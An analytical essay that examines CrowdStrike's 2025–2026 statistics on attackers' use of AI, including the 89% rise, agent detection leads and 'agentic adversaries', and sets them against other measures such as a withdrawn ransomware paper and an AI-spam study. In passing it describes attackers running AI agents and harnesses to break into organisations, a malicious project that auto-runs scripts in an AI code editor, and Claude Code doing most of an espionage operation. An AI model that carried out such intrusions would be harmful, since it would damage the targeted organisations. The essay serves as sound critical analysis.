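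How much AI raises output depends on how much of the work it takes over. If the same people work the same hours, they must cut the average time per attack by 47% to carry out 89% more attacks, because 1 ÷ 1.89 is about 0.53. PUNK SPIDER's 134% increase would require a 57% cut. The group's known AI scripts handled only a few tasks after a break-in. If an intrusion takes 20 hours and the scripts save two hours, the group can carry out only 11% more intrusions.

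AI could also raise attackers' output without saving them time, for example if better lures fool more people or if coding help lets less skilled attackers take part. A large effect is more plausible for FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, whose operators use AI for most of the tasks in their fake jobs.

The growth rates in CrowdStrike's chart don't rise with the amount of AI use. If the percentages belong to the groups in the order listed, PUNK SPIDER grew faster than FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, which used AI much more heavily. RENAISSANCE SPIDER grew by 88%, although its only reported use of AI was translation. Four groups are too few to rule out a relationship, but they don't provide evidence of one.

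### The missing comparison group

CrowdStrike gives no growth rate for groups not known to use AI. An 89% rise among AI users would stand out if the other groups' attacks rose by 20%, but not if they also rose by about 89%. The statement that "most" threat actors using AI increased their attacks has the same weakness, because most of the others may have done so too.

The company's other growth rates can't fill the gap:

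| What CrowdStrike measured | Increase | Why it is not a control |
|---|---|---|
| Activity by Chinese groups | 38% | Some Chinese operations used AI, and their aims differ from those of criminal groups |
| Incidents linked to North Korea | 130% | They include FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's |
| Cloud-conscious intrusions | 37% | This is a type of attack, which AI users also carry out |
| Interactive intrusions, in which a person controls the attack | 27% | They include attacks by AI users, and the figure comes from the 2025 hunting report, which covers a different period |

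The North Korean figure may even be evidence against a special effect of AI. Activity by the country's other groups apparently grew even faster than FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's, although CrowdStrike's 2026 report doesn't identify those groups as AI users. They may use AI undetected, but their growth shows that a rise of more than 89% isn't limited to known AI users.

The 27% reported by CrowdStrike is the closest to an overall rate, but converting it into a rate for everyone else requires knowing how many attacks AI users carried out:

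growth of other groups = (overall growth − AI users' share of first-year attacks × 89%) ÷ (1 − that share)

The 27% rise in all attacks and the 89% rise in attacks by AI users cover different periods. If they covered the same period, the growth in other groups' attacks would depend on AI users' share of first-year attacks. It would be about 20% if that share was 10%, and almost zero if it was 30%. CrowdStrike should be able to calculate the other groups' actual growth from its own records.

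### How labelling can inflate the increase

Even with that rate, a comparison could mislead, because busier groups give analysts more chances to find AI use. Suppose two groups use AI equally often, and AI has no effect on how many attacks they carry out. Each attack in 2025 has a 1% chance of exposing the group's AI use, and analysts draw up a list of AI users at the end of the year. A group that carries out n attacks that year then has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of being labeled an AI user.

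| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Attacks in 2025 | Chance of being labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 200 | 87% |
| B | 50 | 50 | 39% |

Together, the groups' attacks rise by 150%, from 100 to 250. The expected total for labelled groups is the sum of each group's attacks multiplied by its chance of being labelled. This total rises by about 206%, from about 63 attacks in 2024 to 193 in 2025. The extra 56 percentage points come entirely from the labelling, because group A's growth made analysts more likely to notice its AI use.

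The distortion is larger when evidence of AI is rare. The expected total for labelled groups rises by 236% if each attack has a 0.1% chance of revealing AI use, and by 156% if the chance is 5%. The second figure is close to the true rate because analysts would probably identify both groups.

Using only evidence from 2024 would remove the distortion in this example, since both groups made 50 attacks that year and would have the same chance of being labelled. CrowdStrike already knew in 2024 that FAMOUS CHOLLIMA used AI, so the group's growth in 2025 can't be why it was labelled. The evidence on FANCY BEAR came from one unusual piece of malware rather than a large number of attacks. The size of the distortion in the 89% figure is therefore unknown, but it would tend to push the figure up.

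Growth can also lead a group to use AI. A ransomware group with twice as many victims has more repetitive work to automate and perhaps more money to spend on tools. AI use and attacks would then rise together even if AI had not caused the growth.

### Why PUNK SPIDER may have grown

Both CrowdStrike and an outside source found that PUNK SPIDER's activity more than doubled, so the growth is not just a product of CrowdStrike's monitoring. Comparitech's *Akira ransomware* (2025) counted 272 attacks claimed by users of the group's Akira ransomware in 2024 and 683 in the first 11 months of 2025, a rise of 151%. This figure is based on criminals' claims, so it isn't directly comparable with CrowdStrike's 134% rise in intrusions.

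#### New affiliates

Many ransomware groups provide the software and a site for leaking stolen data, while partners called affiliates carry out attacks for a share of the ransom. When a group collapses, its affiliates can move to another. LockBit suffered major disruption in late 2024, and RansomHub closed in April 2025. According to Symantec's *Ransomware*, Akira and three other operations quickly won over the two groups' affiliates. Attacks claimed on leak sites rose only 0.8% overall, from 4,701 to 4,737, so much of Akira's growth could be work that affiliates used to do for other groups.

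*Ransomware Under Pressure*, by Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues at Google (2026), reports much more growth overall. Leak-site posts rose by almost 50% in 2025, though the paper also says that Akira and its rival Qilin filled the gap left by other groups. Symantec's figure is lower partly because it excludes attacks that only steal data. Symantec found a 23% rise when it included them. The Google researchers also warn that groups usually list only victims who refuse to pay, so posts can increase because fewer victims pay. If overall growth was nearer 50%, movement between groups explains less of Akira's rise, but Akira still grew much faster than the total.

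The timing of Akira's increase fits LockBit's decline better than RansomHub's closure. Sophos' *GOLD SAHARA*, a profile of Akira under another name, describes the group listing about 25 victims a month until late 2024 and more than 50 a month afterwards. RansomHub was still operating when that increase began. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which police disrupt a group, its affiliates scatter, and surviving groups absorb them.

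#### A flaw in SonicWall devices

Akira's attackers also had effective ways to break into networks. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024), a joint advisory that American and European agencies updated in November 2025, lists Punk Spider among the names associated with Akira. It describes attackers exploiting a flaw in SonicWall products, using stolen VPN logins and entering through VPNs that lacked multifactor authentication.

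According to Comparitech, Akira claimed 225 attacks in the first quarter of 2025, slowed from April to July and then surged again as it exploited the flaw. Arete's *August 2025 ransomware trends data insights* (2025) attributes almost half of that month's ransomware and extortion attacks to Akira, and says the group had already exploited the same flaw in late 2024 and early 2025. Steady use of AI scripts would not explain two surges with a lull between them. AI may still have helped affiliates handle the extra victims faster, in which case the flaw and AI both contributed.

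Qilin grew even faster than Akira. Digitalisation World's *Ransomware surge* reports that Qilin's activity rose 420% in 2025, yet CrowdStrike doesn't mention Qilin by that name in its chapter on AI. Qilin's affiliates may use AI too, but a simpler explanation for the growth of both groups is that both could recruit from collapsed rivals.

#### Cryptocurrency prices and smaller ransoms

In its overview of cybercrime, CrowdStrike suggests another cause, writing that rising cryptocurrency prices, up 55.1% for Bitcoin and 88.5% for Monero, "further amplified eCrime activity" by raising the potential profit from extortion. This is plausible, but the ransom data don't clearly support it. Sadayappan and colleagues cite figures showing that average demands fell from $2 million to $1.34 million and that the share of victims who paid reached a record low in late 2025.

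Lower profits could lead to more attacks. The Google researchers think some groups may be attacking more small organisations because big ones have become harder to extort. In leaked chats from 2024, a member of Black Basta suggested that smaller networks would be more effective targets. A group that needs more victims to earn the same income would attack more often whether or not it used AI.

### North Korea's need for money

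FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's fake employees earn money for North Korea's government, which is under heavy sanctions. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries, estimates that a North Korean IT worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). At those rates, 1,000 workers would bring in $42 million to $120 million a year. The workers' earnings go back to state organisations involved in weapons, construction and buying consumer goods. The MSMT countries say in a joint statement that North Korea steals or fraudulently obtains billions of dollars for its weapons programmes.

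The government can increase this income by assigning more people to the work. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reports that North Korea had sent IT workers to at least eight countries and planned to send 40,000 labourers to Russia, including several delegations of IT workers. If the government doubled the number of IT workers and each applied for as many jobs as before, applications would double without any contribution from AI.

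Neither source gives yearly totals, so it is unclear whether the workforce grew in 2025 or by how much. AI and the government's demand for money could also reinforce each other. Less qualified people can hold these jobs if AI helps them with English, interviews and coding, which might make it worthwhile to assign more people to the work. AI would then help make possible an expansion driven by the demand for money.

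### What CrowdStrike's caution adds

CrowdStrike is more careful about AI's effects in the body of its report than in its publicity. It writes that AI "primarily enhances established tactics, techniques, and procedures" rather than creating new kinds of attack, and it makes similarly modest claims about AI-generated scripts and LAMEHUG. These judgements are more credible because CrowdStrike sells protection against AI-powered attackers and so has little commercial reason to play down the threat.

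AI could have greatly increased the number of attacks without giving attackers new techniques. A criminal who uses it to write phishing emails ten times faster, for example, may reach many more people. But if AI did cause the 89% increase, it must have done so mainly by making familiar work faster, cheaper or easier, and CrowdStrike doesn't measure speed, cost or ease for the groups it counts.

If AI makes attacks easier, it should also attract new attackers, but the evidence is mixed. In CSO Online's *The rise of the evasive adversary* (2026), Meyers says that CrowdStrike named about as many new adversaries in 2025 as the year before. But CrowdStrike names a group only after studying it, so newcomers may take time to appear in its totals. Digitalisation World reports 73 new ransomware groups in 2025 and suggests that AI lowered the barriers to entry.

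CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in readers concluding that AI drove the rise. In its recommendations, it writes that organisations "must augment analysts with specialized AI agents" to keep up with attackers, and it sells such agents. That interest could influence which figures it promotes and how it words them. Its analysts may still be right about AI's importance, even though the 89% figure doesn't establish it.

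### A comparison that would isolate the effect

The simplest improvement would be to publish the growth rate for groups without the AI label, calculated in the same way as the 89%. A better test would compare groups that had started using AI with similar groups that had not. Analysts would need to:

- identify the AI users from evidence gathered before the period in which they measure growth
- match groups by motive, size, methods and earlier growth
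- count attacks on the same customers, using the same detection methods throughout
- keep groups that disbanded in the totals

Suppose the AI users' attacks rose by 89% and those of the matched groups by 60%. If both would have grown at the same rate without AI, then for every 100 attacks the AI users made in the first year, AI would account for 29 of the 89 extra attacks, and the other 60 would have happened anyway.

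AI can't have started the fall in breakout times, which Meyers presents as a sign of its effect. The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year. It then fell to 62, 48 and 29 over the next three years. AI may have accelerated the trend, since the 2025 drop of about 40% was the largest in percentage terms. CrowdStrike has published no comparable series for attacks by AI-enabled groups, so readers can't tell whether the 89% increase also continues an earlier trend.

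Some groups in the comparison set would be using AI without analysts knowing. If AI increases attacks, they would raise the set's growth and make AI's effect look smaller than it is. As AI use spreads, analysts may run out of groups that don't use it. They could then compare a group's activity before and after an AI company bans its accounts, though the result would be hard to interpret if the group switched to another model.

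## Other ways of counting AI in attacks

Between August and December 2026, CrowdStrike published several more figures on AI and attackers. These count different things from the 89% figure, so they don't update it. Where CrowdStrike doesn't explain a figure, the table gives the most likely reading of its wording.

| Figure | Unit | Evidence of AI use | Denominator or comparison | What it can show |
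|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% rise (February) | Attacks, probably all those by groups known to use AI | At least one finding for each group | Attacks in 2024, probably by the same groups | How much busier these groups became |
| 2.5 times (August) | Detection leads | An AI agent set off the lead | Leads set off by people | How much agents add to the hunters' workload |
| 16% and 8% (August) | Techniques in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue | AI was the tool or the target | All ATLAS techniques observed | Which AI-related techniques are common |
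| About 26 (September) | Groups | Not stated, apparently an agent used in an intrusion | Groups tracked in the year before | How far agents have spread among groups |
| Four (October) | Threat actors | A detailed study of each one | None | How attackers run agents |
| Almost half (December) | Attacks | Not stated | All attacks tracked in about a month | How common AI use is, if the rule were known |

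### Detection leads from AI agents

A detection lead is activity that CrowdStrike's automated systems flag as worth checking. The company's August comparison of leads differs between its hunting report and its press release. In the hunting report, CrowdStrike writes that leads triggered by AI agents were "now tracking at 2.5x the rate" of those triggered by humans. This compares totals, with 250 agent leads for every 100 human ones. In the press release, CrowdStrike writes that agent leads "grew at 2.5x the rate", which compares growth rates.

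Agent leads can grow faster than human leads and still be far fewer. Suppose human leads rose from 100 to 110 and agent leads from 20 to 25. Agent leads would have grown 2.5 times as fast (25% against 10%), but there would still be more than four human leads for every agent lead.

The comparison of totals is probably the right one, since CrowdStrike also uses it on the report's download page. Just before the 2.5 figure, the hunting report mentions "significant growth" in agent leads without giving a rate. Whoever wrote the press release may have merged the two statements. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) dates the figure to just the first quarter of 2026, although the hunting report covers a full year.

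Most of these agents probably belong to CrowdStrike's customers. In a blog post, CrowdStrike links the figure to "widespread AI adoption" and warns that defenders find it harder to tell malicious activity from expected AI behaviour. SecurityBrief attributes it to coding assistants, software agents and AI business tools. A legitimate agent could easily look suspicious. Running commands through a scripting tool and finding out which user is logged in were among the attacker techniques CrowdStrike saw most often in the year to June 2026, and a coding assistant may do both while fixing a bug.

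If agents and people together triggered all 14 million daily leads at a ratio of 2.5 to 1, agents would account for 10 million of them. Customers get only about 100 notifications a day, for leads of every kind. One notification can cover many leads, but the gap is so wide that the ratio isn't even a rough measure of attacks.

The ratio also doesn't show that an agent is riskier than an employee, because CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of agents or people behind the leads. The ratio could reflect a few agents that constantly set off alarms or many that seldom do.

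CrowdStrike encourages a different reading by placing the 2.5 figure right after the 89% in the introduction to the hunting report. eSecurity Planet also puts the two figures together and calls the leads "AI-generated", which could suggest that CrowdStrike's own AI produced them.

### Shares of AI-related techniques

In its hunting report, CrowdStrike writes that techniques for gaining access to an AI model made up 16% of all the MITRE ATLAS techniques it observed, and techniques for damaging or misusing an organisation's AI systems made up 8%. These percentages don't show what share of attacks used either kind of technique.

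Every technique in ATLAS involves AI, so both percentages are shares of AI-related activity and exclude other attacks. If AI-related attacks became ten times as common but kept the same mix of techniques, the percentages would not change.

The total also includes attacks on AI, which an attacker can carry out without using AI. In January and February 2026, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA sent developers at cryptocurrency companies software projects with hidden malicious scripts. When a developer opened one of the projects in a particular AI-centred code editor, an ordinary feature of the editor ran the scripts automatically. CrowdStrike treats this as one of the most sophisticated AI supply chain attacks.

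### Groups that run AI agents

The figure of 26 "agentic adversaries" comes from an interview with Adam Meyers at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's own conference (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). Meyers said "something like 26" and did not define "agentic adversaries". The outlet was a paid media partner of the event, though it states that sponsors had no editorial control.

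Meyers compared 30 days with the whole year before them. The year would normally include more groups, because they have more time to appear. If it still produced fewer than 26, at least some of the groups seen in the 30 days must have been new to the list. They may have only recently started to use agents, or CrowdStrike may have become better at recognising them. The figure counts groups, so a group that tried an agent once adds as much to it as one that uses agents every day.

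CrowdStrike came closer to a definition in a report published on 21 October. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the company distinguished between using AI to create tools and running campaigns "in which AI agents make decisions and execute commands". RENAISSANCE SPIDER's translated lures and PUNK SPIDER's scripts would not count as the second kind. FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG is a borderline case, because the model supplied the commands but the attackers had set the requests in advance.

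The October report describes four threat actors. Two had sophisticated harnesses, the software that connects a language model to other tools and lets it act. The other two had simple harnesses but still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to expanding such a campaign was the budget for tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, rather than engineering difficulty. It expected low-skilled attackers to become much more dangerous over the following 12 months.

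Four is the number of case studies, not the number of groups that use agents, so it doesn't contradict Meyers's 26. CrowdStrike writes that it had documented "several incidents" of this kind in 2026, a surprisingly modest phrase a few weeks after Meyers's interview. Meyers may have been using a looser definition, or the company may have studied only a few of the 26 closely enough to publish.

A count of groups can miss attacks, as two campaigns using a tool called ARTEX show. In early October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described the theft of data from financial institutions by attackers whose infrastructure CrowdStrike had found but whom it couldn't name. Later that month, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a named group using ARTEX, along with DeepSeek and another commercial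 model, against several high-value targets. Only the second campaign could add to a count of named adversaries, although both used AI in much the same role.

### "Almost half" of attacks

On 2 December 2026, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, appeared on CNBC's investment programme *Mad Money*. Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, reports him as saying that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. Thoelcke paraphrases him and gives no totals or definition of "AI-assisted".

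This appears to be the figure many readers took the 89% to be. The statement calls the attacks "AI-assisted", which suggests a count of individual attacks that used AI, and it gives a share rather than a rate of growth. CrowdStrike's later writing gives this reading some support, because by August the company was saying that criminal and state groups routinely used generative AI. If Kurtz had meant every attack by any group known to use AI, the share would probably have been well above half, unless many of the tracked attacks had no known author.

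Calculating the share of attacks that use AI requires evidence about individual attacks, however, and CrowdStrike had acknowledged in its report on 2024 that it could see little of how adversaries used language models. Agents may have made AI use easier to detect, since they can leave traces that a translated phishing email doesn't. VAULT PANDA's agent averaged 19 commands a minute for almost an hour. A person could hardly type that fast for so long, though an ordinary script could run commands much faster. Meyers also said that hunters had watched the agent "learn in real time", which a script doesn't do.

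As attackers move from AI-written text to agents, analysts may recognise a larger share of their AI use even if the total stays the same. CrowdStrike was also looking harder. On 30 October, just before the month Kurtz described, the company announced that it was expanding OverWatch's hunting "across AI".

Kurtz also said in the interview that 12,000 versions of a Chinese attack toolkit called "Artx", probably ARTEX, were in use. Users describe a goal in plain language, such as breaking into a particular company, and the toolkit's agents carry it out. We can't tell from this figure how many attackers there are, since one person can make many versions and many people can share one.

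Kurtz was speaking to investors shortly after CrowdStrike reported its quarterly results. Thoelcke notes that the company's product for securing AI agents had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in its first year. CrowdStrike's commercial interest in the subject had grown since February. Kurtz gave his figure in speech and without a definition, so it is weaker evidence than the 89%, which at least has a stated period and wording that the company has repeated.

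### Why these figures don't form a trend

CrowdStrike hasn't published the same measure for two dates, so the numbers can't establish a trend in which attacks by AI users rose by 89% in 2025, agents overtook people in early 2026, 26 groups had agents by September and AI assisted half of all attacks by December. That account may still be broadly right.

The choice of measure affects how to count SLIM SPIDER, a criminal group that attacks Brazilian banks and payment companies. CrowdStrike found that the group ran a scanning tool with Ollama, software that lets people run AI models on their own computers. The AI sorted the online interfaces of possible targets into 16 categories, such as banking and cryptocurrency, and ranked them.

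- Under the most likely rule for the 89%, every SLIM SPIDER attack would count.
- Under an attack-level rule, only attacks that made use of the scanner would count.
- SLIM SPIDER probably wouldn't be an "agentic adversary" on this evidence, because CrowdStrike describes the AI as sorting and ranking, not as choosing and running commands.
- The AI would probably set off no agent leads, since it worked on the attackers' side and not on a customer's computer.

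Calculating a growth rate from Kurtz's share requires an earlier share to compare it with. Suppose CrowdStrike tracked 1,000 attacks in the month before the interview and 480 were AI-assisted. If 100 of the 1,000 attacks it tracked in the same month of 2025 were AI-assisted, the number rose by 380%, but if 400 were, it rose by only 20%. A reader can't tell from the 89% figure which case is closer to what happened.

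The data also changed, because CrowdStrike began including automated attacks in its hunting report, and Kurtz's "attacks" may include them too. In a single day in May 2026, for example, the criminal group ALTERED SPIDER used self-spreading malware to compromise more than 300 software components, which could be counted as more than 300 attacks or as one campaign.

The individual cases are better evidence of change than the numbers. In February, CrowdStrike wrote that attackers had not adopted agents at scale in 2025. By October, it had described named and unnamed attackers using agents against real targets on more than one continent. These cases support the view that agents became more important in 2026, but they don't provide a rate.

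### Measures from outside CrowdStrike

Other researchers have tried to estimate how much of a particular kind of attack involves AI. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) examined ransomware in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, which the MIT Sloan School of Management later withdrew. A team from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda examined unwanted email. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* quotes a third figure, from an account of a single operation.

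| Figure | Unit | Evidence of AI use | Denominator | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.83% of ransomware | Incidents by groups said to use AI | Disputed, and partly based on advisories that don't mention AI | Recorded ransomware incidents | Nothing reliable |
| 51% of spam, 14% of business email compromise | Emails | A detector's judgement of the text | Emails of each kind in the dataset, April 2025 | How common AI-written text is |
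| 80–90% of one operation | Tasks | An account of how the attacker used Claude Code | Tasks in that operation | How far the attacker automated it |

#### The withdrawn ransomware paper

A working paper dated 10 April 2025 attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware events to groups using AI. Two of its four authors worked at MIT Sloan and two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products.

This is an actor-level count, as the 89% probably is. Suppose four groups carry out 800 of 1,000 ransomware attacks, and each has used a chatbot once to write a ransom note. An actor-level count gives 80%, although AI played a part in only four attacks. The paper's title nevertheless called the attacks themselves "AI-Driven", and news coverage described them the same way. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that more than 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence".

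The period the percentage covers is also unclear. Sivesind applies it to about 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024, while Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* describes it as a share of attacks in 2024. If Techzine is right, Sivesind's total is wrong.

The paper had been public for about six months when security researchers criticized it. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, found that the paper cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, none of which mentions AI. The researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025, and Techzine reports that the school said a revised version was being prepared.

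Beaumont's main argument, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, is that the companies that investigate breaches keep finding the same old entry methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched network devices. This is a strong objection to the paper's claim that AI was "automating entire attack sequences", but a weaker one to the idea that ransomware groups use AI at all, since PUNK SPIDER ran its AI-generated scripts after getting in by ordinary means. Beaumont also says that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", which goes too far because FunkSec's author had written ransomware with AI help by early 2025.

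Missing evidence hurt the ransomware paper more than counting by group did. CrowdStrike has published specific cases for the groups it names, so that criticism doesn't automatically apply to the 89%. But the ransomware paper's figure was at least a percentage of a known set of incidents, and outsiders could check some of the sources behind it. CrowdStrike's readers have neither a known set of incidents nor sources they can check for the 89%.

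#### Spam and fraudulent email

The email study measures AI use in the attacks themselves. Its data, described in Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), are unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The team trained a detector to judge from an email's text whether a language model had written it. The team assumed that people had written nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it could treat any of those that the detector flagged as AI-written as mistakes.

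Columbia University reports that AI wrote at least about 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025. In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send money. These messages are often written for one recipient, while a spammer may send the same advertisement to millions. A Columbia professor on the team says in Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers* that people still wrote the vast majority of the more targeted emails, but the AI-written share was rising steadily.

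The older emails reveal the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written emails that it wrongly flags. They can't reveal how many AI-written emails it misses. Both rates affect the estimate:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise are the shares the detector flagged, and that it catches 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The true shares would then be about 63% and 16%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human emails instead, they would be about 61% and 12%, so false positives matter more for the smaller figure. The team used its most precise detector, which normally means one with few false positives, and calls its estimates conservative.

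Some spammers may have used language models before ChatGPT came out, in which case the detector correctly flagged a few of the older emails counted as its mistakes. People's writing may also have changed since 2022, for example because they picked up phrases from chatbots, so the detector's error rate on older emails may not apply to newer human writing.

Even so, the study has several things the 89% figure lacks. The team applied a stated test to emails from before and after ChatGPT's release, which gave them a baseline period with almost no AI use, and they reported the results as shares of a defined set of messages. The method doesn't depend on attribution, so it also counts AI-written emails from unknown senders.

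For the same reason, the study can't show whether hacking groups such as FAMOUS CHOLLIMA or PUNK SPIDER sent more emails in 2025, or whether AI-written messages led to more break-ins. The AI-written share could also rise without any increase in spam, if the same senders switched to AI and sent as much as before. Because the study counts individual emails, a few busy senders can dominate the result. The researchers found that attackers used AI to produce many versions of the same message, each of which presumably counts separately.

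The study also supports CrowdStrike's cautious view that AI mostly improves existing methods. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author as saying attackers mainly used AI to reduce typing and grammar mistakes "rather than altering attack strategies".

#### The share of the work done by AI

AI companies can measure how much an attacker asked a model to do, which security companies rarely see. CrowdStrike quotes an account of a person directing several copies of Claude Code, which did 80–90% of the work. The account closely matches the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

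This percentage describes how work was divided within one operation. Although it is close to the 89% and the 80.83%, it doesn't mean that AI carries out 80–90% of attacks. It also depends on what counts as a task. If an agent scans 90 computers and a person makes 10 decisions about which to break into, counting each scan and each decision as one task gives the agent 90% of the tasks, even though the person's decisions may have mattered more.

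A company could instead count the accounts it bans for helping with attacks. But one group can open several accounts, and the count would rise if the company simply hired more investigators.
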